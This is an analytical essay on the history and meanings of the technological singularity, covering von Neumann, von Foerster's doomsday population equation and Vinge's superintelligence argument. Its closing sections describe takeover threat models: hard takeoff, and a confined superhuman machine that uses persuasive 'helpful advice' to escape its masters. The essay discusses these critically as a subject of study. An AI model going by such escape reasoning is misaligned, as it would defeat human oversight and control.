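# The technological singularity as a threshold beyond which human life cannot continue in its present form

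## What does "singularity" mean when applied to human history?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or short period in history after which human life could not continue in its present form. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to human history. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), recalled a conversation with him about "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the creation of minds greater than human would cause this change. The philosopher Max More and the Extropians, a group that formed around the magazine *Extropy* in the late 1980s, treated the singularity as a transition from human beings to something beyond them.

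Other writers have used the word for different things. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings, including the steady speeding-up of technology and the moment when it starts to slow down. It also notes that some critics would rather drop the term. The meanings vary partly because the word began as a metaphor, and mathematics and physics offer several concepts to which history can be compared.

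### A pole, an essential singularity and an event horizon

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The simplest case is a pole, such as the one at t = T in the function 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is a fixed future date, both in years. With ten years to go the function equals 0.1, with one year to go it equals 1, and with one day to go it equals 365. At T it is undefined, because the denominator is zero. Anyone who likens history to this function is claiming that some quantity, such as population or the speed of invention, grows past every limit as a definite date approaches.

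Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three engineers at the University of Illinois, made that comparison at least half in earnest in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them to a curve of the form N = K/(T − t)^k. The best fit put k at 0.990, which makes the curve very nearly the simple pole above, and T at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for two thousand years of patchy data. They expected such a shape because people communicate, so a larger population may organise itself better against nature and grow faster per head.

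Their full title gave doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Just over 8 billion people were alive on that day. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, also in Gibbs, the curve matched the actual population fairly well until about 1993. After that it rose far too fast, giving nearly 17 billion people for the start of 2016. Cohen attributes the error to von Foerster's failure to allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

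A pole is in one way the least mysterious kind of singularity, because anyone with the right curve can predict its date long in advance. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, and Napoleon to within 30. But the curve can't describe what happens after the predicted date T, because 1/(T − t) then becomes negative and a population can't be negative.

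An essential singularity is much less regular than a pole. It belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers of the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers fill a plane, so one can approach a point from any side. The standard example is e^(1/z) near z = 0. As z approaches 0 along the positive numbers, the function grows without limit, and at z = 0.1 it is already about 22,000. Along the negative numbers it shrinks toward 0, and at z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. Along the imaginary axis its size stays exactly 1 while its value circles the origin faster and faster. Near a pole, by contrast, a function becomes enormous from every side.

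If e^(1/z) equals 5, then 1/z must be a logarithm of 5. The number 5 has infinitely many complex logarithms, given by 1.609 + 2πin for every integer n. Each gives a solution, z = 1/(1.609 + 2πin), and these solutions get closer to zero as n grows. The same method works for every target except 0, so the function takes every value but 0 infinitely often inside any circle around z = 0, however small. Émile Picard proved that functions behave this way near every essential singularity, with at most one value missing.

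Applied to history, a pole would let people expect something huge, whereas knowing only that an essential singularity is near would give them no basis for extrapolating what comes next. The comparison is limited, because history runs along a single line, and e^(1/z) follows a definite course along any one straight line into zero. Still, Ulam may have had the technical sense in mind. In the same memoir, he described von Neumann's way of forecasting events as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. Ulam may also have just meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

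The remaining comparison comes from physics. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that in theoretical models of a black hole, all of the mass is squeezed into an infinitesimal volume at the centre, called the singularity, where gravity approaches infinity. Around it lies the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. Writers on the future often say "singularity" when they mean the horizon. Vinge described science-fiction authors who felt "an opaque wall across the future", which resembles the event horizon because it blocks the view.

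An event horizon does not imply infinite speed, and it depends on where the observer stands. According to the standard theory, a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the boundary. If history has a similar horizon, people living through the change might find that each day follows sensibly from the one before, even though nobody a generation earlier could have described it.

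### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Only the pole has to do with how fast things grow, and it requires hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth the doublings speed up. If the first takes ten years, the next might take five, the one after that two and a half, and so on, each half as long as the last. The total, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., approaches 20 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows this way follows the formula 20/(20 − t), which has a pole at year 20.

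| Size of the quantity | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

The exponential quantity also gets very large, exceeding a 1 followed by thirty zeros after a thousand years. But it is finite on every date, and no date is special, because it grows by the same factor in every ten-year period. The "knee" where a chart of it seems to turn upward depends on the chart's scale.

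Von Foerster's population curve is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes roughly half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that world population on this curve was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Actual population growth peaked in the 1960s, at about the time von Foerster's paper came out.

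Many people who predict a singularity have only exponential growth in mind, but the computer scientist Toby Walsh has objected that exponential growth contains no singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) contrasted 1/(1 − t), which approaches infinity as t approaches 1, with 2^t, which is finite for every value of t. He added that whether growth in intelligence is exponential depends on how intelligence is measured, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

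Walsh offered these points as quibbles. They are fair criticisms of the vocabulary, but they do little to weaken the idea that human life in its present form might end, since that would not require anything infinite. Sandberg found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible. He named one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory describes a collapsing universe that ends in an infinite state of information. Sandberg also regretted that the word "singularity" had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

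A finite-time singularity, meaning a date on which a growth equation yields an infinite value, is better read as a date by which the equation must have stopped holding. Sandberg quotes a line from earlier work on the mathematics, which says that such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The population curve suggests some caution about that claim. Its equation failed more than thirty years before the predicted date, and the new regime turned out to be smaller families. Nobody can tell from such an equation alone whether the break will be dramatic.

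### Transhumanism, posthumans and superintelligence

The break that concerned Vinge and More was a change in the kind of being that lives and acts in the world. They and their readers used three words constantly when writing about it.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to move beyond present human limits. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More (2013) repeats his 1990 definition, which covers philosophies of life that want intelligent life to keep evolving, and to evolve faster, until it has left behind its "currently human form and human limitations". People would use science and technology to bring this about, and "life-promoting principles and values" would guide them. More sees this as an outgrowth of Enlightenment humanism. He says humanists mostly hoped to improve human nature through education and culture, while transhumanists would also alter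 human biology. He cautions that transhumanism does not make progress inevitable or the future safe.

A posthuman is what a person would become if the project succeeded. More has in mind people who chose the change. In his description, they would not suffer from disease, ageing or inevitable death, and would have far greater physical and mental abilities, emotions refined to their own taste, and considerable freedom to shape their bodies, though they would probably face other kinds of trouble. The word is also used more broadly for any being, descended from humans or made by them, whose abilities far exceed those of any present human. This could include a machine.

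Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they are nowhere near superintelligent because they excel in only one field. The word describes a level of ability, regardless of who or what has it. A superintelligent computer might exist while people continued to age and die exactly as before. People might also escape old age and disease, and gain new bodies, long before anyone built or became a superintelligence.

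### Four claims under one word

Applied to human history, "singularity" can mean that change becomes extremely fast, that nobody can foresee what follows, that minds greater than human cause the change, or that human life in its present form ends. Most people who use the word make several of these claims together, and they may be right to, but any of the four could be true while others are false.

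Vinge thought that very rapid progress without superhuman minds would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That would be a strange time to live in, but the people in it would still be recognisably like us. Slow change, however, could carry humanity past a decisive point. Sandberg gives a simple model in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt, and eventually passes X without accelerating. Walsh expected something similar in the real world, with machines reaching superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, and he doubted that runaway growth would follow.

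Unforeseeability is an even easier criterion to meet. According to the SF Encyclopedia, some people argue that present life, with its internet and mobile phones, already lies beyond anything past cultures could have predicted, so some version of the singularity has already happened. They have a point if the word means only a prediction horizon, a time beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Such horizons may also move forward as time passes, staying decades ahead so that no one ever reaches them. And human life in its present form could end without any greater mind being involved, through war, plague, or the extreme overcrowding that von Foerster and his colleagues warned about.

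The best-known attempt to separate the meanings of "singularity" is a 2007 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished three schools, based on accelerating change, an event horizon, and an intelligence explosion, in which minds improve themselves in a feedback loop. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim. The modest claims support each other: change feeds on itself, minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and such minds could design better minds still. But the strong claims contradict each other, because a forecaster who extends today's computing trends smoothly to 2099 cannot also hold that the world after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, or that such minds would make progress much faster than the old trend.

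Yudkowsky's scheme covers the first three claims well. It does not separately include the fourth, the end of human life in its present form, which at most follows from what the schools assert. Yudkowsky also seems to be mistaken in naming Vinge's event horizon as the original meaning of the term. Ulam's report, which Vinge quotes, is decades older than Vinge's writing on the subject, and it concerns whether human affairs could continue. The closest of Sandberg's nine meanings to Ulam's is the "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation such as the succession of humanity by posthumans or machines.

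That fourth claim defines the threshold sense of the word, in which the singularity is the point or short period after which human life cannot continue in its present form, whatever the cause. In this sense, very fast change and superhuman minds are proposed causes of the singularity, and the failure of prediction is a possible sign that it is close.

"Present form" is vague. Farming and industry each changed how nearly everybody lived, but the first farmers and factory workers still grew old, died, and belonged to the most intelligent species on the planet. More's list of what posthumans would escape suggests that the present form of human life ends when ageing and death are no longer inevitable, while Vinge's essay suggests that it ends when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. These changes might not happen at the same time, or in that order.

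## What did von Neumann and Ulam think could not continue?

Von Neumann's idea of a singularity survives in one sentence of the obituary Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them that centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. This "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

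The sentence is a paraphrase. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it, but not around this one, so nobody can tell which of the two mathematicians brought up the word "singularity". He also didn't date the conversation, which could have taken place at almost any time in their friendship of about 25 years.

Ulam seems to have been content with the wording of the singularity sentence. He told Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, that he had written his draft in haste to meet a deadline (letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). He revised other phrases before printing, changing "analytic prolongation", for instance, to the usual English term, "analytic continuation". But the singularity sentence is the same in the draft of December 1957 and the published obituary, and Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change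 a word".

Ulam wrote that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, which leaves open whether the singularity was real or an effect of looking ahead from the 1950s. "Human affairs" normally means politics, war, business and the general running of societies, so the phrase falls well short of a claim that human beings would disappear or give way to something else.

Ulam's account of the conversation does not mention thinking machines, even though the same obituary describes von Neumann's work on electronic computers, his unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system. Vinge, who later quoted the passage, also took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress.

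The remark just before it expresses von Neumann's fear that civilisation would come to value abstract science less: "The interests of humanity may change," he said, and "the present curiosities in science may cease". If the two remarks belong together, part of what could not continue was the wish to do science, and the threshold would involve a change in what people care about.

Two neighbouring sentences are weak evidence for that reading. Ulam introduces the worry about science while discussing the aesthetic standards of mathematics, and he moves on to the other conversation without a linking word. The two ideas are also in tension, since people who had lost their curiosity about science would presumably slow technology down. Perhaps the acceleration comes first and causes the change of interests, but Ulam doesn't suggest this.

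### Running out of Earth

In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) gave his own account of where accelerating technology was leading. *Fortune* published the essay in June 1955, while he was serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, and described his outlook as "constructive pessimism".

Von Neumann begins his argument with industry, which since the mid-eighteenth century had supplied cheaper energy, easier control over what people do, and faster communication. Each of these made the others more effective, and large operations of every kind could go faster as a result. Von Neumann thought that people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, because human reaction times, habits and other physical and psychological factors fix most time scales. Firms, states and armies therefore grew.

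A rough calculation, not from the essay, shows how quickly faster transport could bring the whole Earth within one government's reach. Suppose a government can control any place its orders reach within ten days. If couriers cover 80 kilometres a day, it can control everything within 800 kilometres, an area of about 2 million square kilometres. If trains cover 800 kilometres a day, the radius is 8,000 kilometres, and the area is larger than that of all the land on Earth. No two places are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart, so speeds above about 2,000 kilometres a day add no territory.

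Von Neumann called room for expansion a safety factor, because the world could absorb the tensions that technology created as long as industry could keep spreading into new territory and political units could keep merging into larger ones. By the middle of the twentieth century, those units had grown nearly as large as the planet allowed, and he wrote that "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room". He saw early phases of the crisis in 1914 and clear signs of it in the 1940s, and he expected it to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He did not blame it on accidents or mistakes, and he wrote that "nobody can say" how it would end or what would follow.

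The essay only briefly explains why territory would absorb tension, but its military examples make the idea clearer. A large country can lose a battle, retreat, and still have time to recover. According to von Neumann, by 1940 even the bigger states of western Europe were too small for that, and only Russia could survive a major defeat without collapsing. Aircraft and then nuclear weapons made every country too small. Attacks had become too fast for any defence to respond in time, and existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

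Climate was his most unusual example. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He therefore thought deliberate changes were feasible. A microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field would make it reflect less sunlight and melt, at about the cost of a railway system. He expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades. Because a measure in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, he thought such intervention would tie nations together even more closely than the threat of nuclear war did. It could also lead to forms of climatic warfare that nobody had yet imagined.

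Von Neumann, who had helped to design the modern computer, also discussed automation in the essay. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that performed millions of operations a second and made only a few errors a day or week. He expected people to use them for industrial control, logistics and economic planning, and he classed all these uses as better communication of information within an organisation. He did not suggest that the machines would become more intelligent than humans.

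All these techniques were useful and all could do harm at a great distance, so von Neumann rejected the obvious remedy of banning the dangerous ones. He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and that even military secrecy rarely kept them apart for more than about five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, but an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled the disputes that made the ban necessary. Above all, he thought industrial civilisation would not accept such restraint unless disaster had already struck. He would have preferred to see war abolished, but doubted that revulsion at the Second World War would last any longer than revulsion at the First.

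This left von Neumann with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political forms, which he did not try to describe. He had some hope because humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

Von Neumann had seen little chance of a stable balance between the superpowers, but 1980 passed without a nuclear war. Ulam reports that von Neumann had also forecast the events leading to the Second World War with amazing accuracy, but then wrongly thought another calamity was likely almost immediately. Ulam suspected that he expected people to behave too much like players in game theory. The climate has kept warming, but nobody controls it in the way he foresaw in the essay.

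The argument also has a weak point. It assumes that human reaction times fix the pace of events, so faster technology has to affect a larger area rather than shorten operations. Automation could remove that limit. If machines made the decisions, operations could take less time, and the size of the Earth might matter less than how slowly people react. Von Neumann discussed both reaction times and automation in the same essay but did not connect them.

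### How far the essay explains the obituary

The essay is the best available evidence of what von Neumann believed. Like Ulam's sentence, it starts from accelerating technology and does not mention superhuman minds or describe what lies beyond the threshold. If the essay explains Ulam's sentence, what could not continue was a world of separate sovereign states that dealt with each new increase in power by spreading out.

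That would be an environmental threshold. Human activity outgrows its surroundings, and human life then has to change even if people's bodies and minds do not.

But the essay never uses the word "singularity", and the undated conversation may have come years before it. Ulam's phrase about changes in the mode of human life sounds broader than geopolitics, and nothing in the essay matches the worry that scientific curiosity might cease. In the essay, von Neumann asked whether people could make "the required adjustments with the necessary speed" and leaned toward yes, while Ulam's sentence expresses no such optimism. It seems fair to treat the environmental reading as the most likely meaning of Ulam's sentence, but not as something von Neumann is known to have said about a singularity.

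### A threshold with a date

Two years after the obituary, von Foerster and his colleagues gave an environmental threshold an equation and a date. Ecologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly per head as it becomes more crowded. The doomsday law rests on the opposite assumption. In the simplest version, growth per head is proportional to the number of people, N. A population twice as large then grows twice as fast per head, so it adds four times as many people a year:

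dN/dt = cN²

Here c is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N, the inverse of the population, falls by the same amount, c, every year. The population therefore follows a hyperbolic curve and becomes infinite on a definite date, the doomsday, when 1/N reaches zero.

Their fitted version differs only slightly from this:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

At the start of 2000, for example, 26.87 years remained. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives 6.88 billion people. The actual number was 6.13 billion, according to the United Nations estimates in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The law also implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining. The table compares the law's populations and growth rates with the UN estimates. The populations are for 1 January, and the actual growth rates are for the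 year starting on that date.

| Year | Population by the law (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the law | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.03 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.63 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 14.4% | 0.9% |

For more than thirty years after 1960, the world had more people than the law predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction halfway to doomsday. After that the law soon became useless, giving a figure about 12 per cent too high in 2000 and more than three times the actual population by 2020.

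Writers disagree about when the law failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s, whereas MacEachern, according to Gibbs, dated the failure to about 1993. The growth rates explain the difference. Actual growth peaked in 1963 at 2.3 per cent, well above the law's figure for that year, then fell below the law's figure in about 1975. By then the world's population was some 12 per cent larger than the law predicted, and the prediction took almost two decades to reach the actual level. The close match in the early 1990s was therefore partly luck, because population growth no longer followed the law.

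### Why growth left the curve

The cause was a fall in births. According to UN figures in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, the average number of children per woman fell from 5.07 in 1965 to 2.32 in 2020. Life expectancy rose from 54 to 72 over the same years, which by itself would have made the population grow faster.

The size of the Earth had little directly to do with it. Von Foerster and his colleagues had rejected the economist Thomas Malthus's old fear that population would outrun the food supply. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, says they were right that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. They feared instead that people would be "squeezed to death", but their equation does not give one person per square metre of land until about eleven hours before the end.

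Biological limits on reproduction would have stopped this growth sooner. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age. If each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by roughly 25 per cent a year. Under the law, growth would exceed that rate from late 2022 onward, so the law had to fail at least four years before the doomsday date it predicted. Growth turned down in the 1960s, long before it came near either limit. Joel Cohen's explanation, that people chose to have smaller families, fits this timing much better than any shortage of food or space.

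Von Foerster had at least considered the possibility. The 1960 paper proposed a population regulator, like a thermostat, that would hold families at a little over two children, and warned that it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that projecting a fixed model forward is hopeless, and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits took effect. The UN puts the world average for 2026 at 2.23 children per woman, close to the regulator's target. Some governments legislated for smaller families, China's most forcefully, but fertility also fell across much of the world without compulsion.

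In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) offers a more general reason why the curve had to bend when it did. He fitted newer data and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. On such a curve, the characteristic time of growth (the time a population would take to grow about 2.7-fold at its current rate) equals the time remaining. It was 300 years in 1730 and 70 years in 1960. Yakovenko argues that the pattern should break down once this time shrinks to about a human lifespan, much as patterns in turbulent fluids break down at very small scales. This resembles von Neumann's premise that human bodies set a pace which technology cannot easily change. Yakovenko's argument is an analogy from physics, though, and does not explain why couples had fewer children.

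The doomsday date has passed. The equation correctly implied that hyperbolic growth could not last beyond it, but did not describe what would follow. Yakovenko replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a curve that levels off and stays level. The UN expects about 10 billion people in 2062 and, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN also puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he worked from slightly lower World Bank figures.

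Even the current fertility rate is uncertain. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, contrary to the UN's estimate. These forecasters all accept that the old trend had to end, but Yakovenko's and the UN's population forecasts for 2062 differ by more than 4 billion people. Predicting what replaces a trend requires knowing what was driving it and what can stop it.

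That also limits what we can learn from the episode about other kinds of growth. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) find that the doomsday law described about 290 years of the industrial era very well, before growth changed pattern over the last six decades. They treat human population as a model for the growth of artificial intelligence and conclude that general constraints can prevent runaway growth in both. Some constraint must stop any quantity from becoming infinite. But population growth fell below the curve early and gradually because parents wanted fewer children, and AI growth may have no equivalent of that choice.

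## How did Vinge tie the threshold to minds greater than human?

Vernor Vinge expected the break to come when humans were no longer the ones inventing, whereas von Neumann feared that human activity would outgrow the Earth and von Foerster feared that the human population would. Vinge had the idea on a scientific panel in 1982, where he first used the phrase "technological singularity". He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had realised things would be very different soon after anyone produced a mind equal to a human one, because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

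Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a 900-word piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He likened the change to the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because to set a story more than a century ahead they now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

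Vinge said little in 1983 about how the greater minds would arise. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he thought that nobody could yet predict the process and that it was "not important". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's warnings of human extinction to Vinge's *Omni* essay. However, the essay's best-known passage is about the limits of understanding, and Vinge took up extinction in his 1993 paper.

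### An empty planet

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) shows the event from the point of view of people who missed it because they were travelling into the far future inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stands still. According to Kirkus Reviews, humanity vanishes inexplicably in the 23rd century, and the survivors gather fifty million years later to rebuild a society. Those who entered their bobbles later have much better technology than those who entered earlier.

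The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 book on science fiction, lists alien invasion, ecological crisis and nuclear war among the survivors' theories. One character instead suggests that by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself. The character guesses that by the middle of that century they could achieve any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, but none that earlier people could understand. The character therefore finds it "absurd" to call the event an extinction.

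The *Introduction* treats this as the only explanation left, but the speaker is partly guessing. The survivors know that human life in its present form stopped, but they have no evidence that would settle why, since they would find an empty planet whether or not this explanation were true. The greater minds in this explanation are people who improved themselves, while most later discussion has been about machines.

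### Four routes to a greater mind

At a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vinge gave the paper that made the idea famous. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

This time he described four ways it might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

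Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but how much confidence it justifies depends on whether the routes can fail separately. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. If they all depended on the same thing, it could be as low as 30 per cent. Vinge wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. In notes he added in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he conceded that the biological route did too, indirectly. The four routes therefore probably justify less confidence than four independent ones would.

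Vinge expected greater minds to speed up progress because thinking is quicker than trial and error. Other animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can imagine the results of their actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that could run such simulations at much higher speed would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. It could also help create still more intelligent minds. Vinge credited the idea of this runaway process to the statistician I. J. Good.

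The comparison is persuasive as long as simulation can replace experiment. Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight spent thinking and two waiting for physical tests. A mind a thousand times faster would do the thinking in about three days, but the project would still take two years. This fivefold gain would transform science if it happened everywhere, but the change would be far less abrupt than Vinge's suggestion that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye". The gain could be far larger in mathematics, where there is little to wait for.

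### The dates

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he knew that experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind would need. At a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, a minority thought the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of the human brain's power. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might need to become ten billion times more powerful to match the brain.

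If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or roughly 15 years, and so arrives in about 2007. A ten-billionfold gain takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, and arrives in about 2042. If the larger gain was needed, Vinge expected hardware to stop improving before that point, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

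No singularity had occurred by 2005, Vinge's lower limit, and he later joked in an interview with Reason that he would stand by that half of the forecast. He also repeated the upper limit of 2030, which in December 2026 is still four years away. The thirty years in his abstract ran out in 2023, but that claim is harder to judge because he predicted only that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

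Machines have come a long way toward what Vinge described. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. Klainerman accepts that such results are impressive, but he doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human direction. He compares this to building a living cell, where chemists have made progress on the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. His doubt applies mainly to what would happen after Vinge's event, because people could build a mind greater than their own and still have to do much of the work of improving it.

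Vinge also named some signs that the singularity was getting closer. Automation would take over higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he started writing, his ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay felt more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Ordinary technical progress would produce the same signs, so they are weak evidence about superhuman minds.

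### Why ordinary progress was not enough

Vinge came across Ulam's sentence while looking for forerunners and read it as a remark about ordinary progress. In the *Locus* interview he said that he and von Neumann both expected a future nobody could know in advance. For Vinge, though, the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

Vinge thought progress would eventually stall if human minds had to do all the work. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a comfortable golden age, but said that transhuman intelligence would upset his prediction. Vinge later liked to quote "Edelson's law", the claim that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially. Only a mind greater than human could keep up with the accumulating knowledge.

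That is a reason to think ordinary progress might slow down, but it does not guarantee that human affairs would survive until it did. The crisis in von Neumann's essay needed only fast weapons and crowded states. Vinge also worried about nuclear war, but he classed it as a catastrophe that might prevent the singularity. The disagreement is therefore partly about which break to call the singularity. The threshold sense leaves the cause open, so either could qualify.

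### From a greater mind to the end of the human era

Vinge put the argument most briefly in a remark quoted by the writer Kevin Kelly and reproduced by Elon University. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as themselves, it would be a small leap to machines that were smarter, and that this would be "the end of the human era."

The existence of a mind greater than human would not be enough to end the human era. If there were only one superhuman computer, and it was very expensive to run and only answered its owners' questions, it would be enormously useful, but people could go on working, voting and raising children much as before. To end the human era, the new minds would have to act faster than people could respond and be beyond human control, and competition would have to stop anyone from holding them back.

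Vinge was less sure about speed than the phrase "blink of an eye" implies. In his 2003 notes he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff because people would have time to plan and experiment. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, especially if it came at the climax of an arms race.

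Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would sooner or later think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

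The prisoner in this thought experiment has plenty of time, but Vinge assumed that a machine would want to escape, as a human prisoner would, and did not explain why. He did consider building rules into the machine's mind, but argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would favour more dangerous machines.

He also argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But people will at least have the chance to shape the minds they build and what those minds want, whereas rabbits had no such influence over humans. The comparison is also limited because, although the rise of humans was a disaster for many species, plenty of wild animals still live much as their ancestors did.

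Even if Vinge was right about speed, control and competition, the most direct conclusion is that humans would stop deciding what happens in the world. Showing that ordinary human life could not continue takes a further step. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible, but in the best future he could imagine, people who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly and might even appear to be the masters.

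If people become superhuman themselves, there may be no outside power to take control from them. But their own lives would change completely, and everyone else would have to live alongside them.

### Could anyone prevent it?

Vinge believed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thought this would remain true even if every government were terrified of the result.

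Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, point out that this appeal to competition was new in 1993. Vinge had added a claim about human society to his claims about technology.

Vinge's argument about the race to build a superhuman mind is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about control. If nobody can control such a mind, the winner gains nothing by building one, and a competitor who understood this would stop just short. Vinge's best answer is that nobody may know where to stop. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

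Suppose a hundred successive improvements each bring a profit and carry a 1 per cent chance of starting a runaway. Each may look worth the risk, but the chance of getting through all hundred safely is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Competition could therefore lead people to cross the threshold without anyone deciding to.
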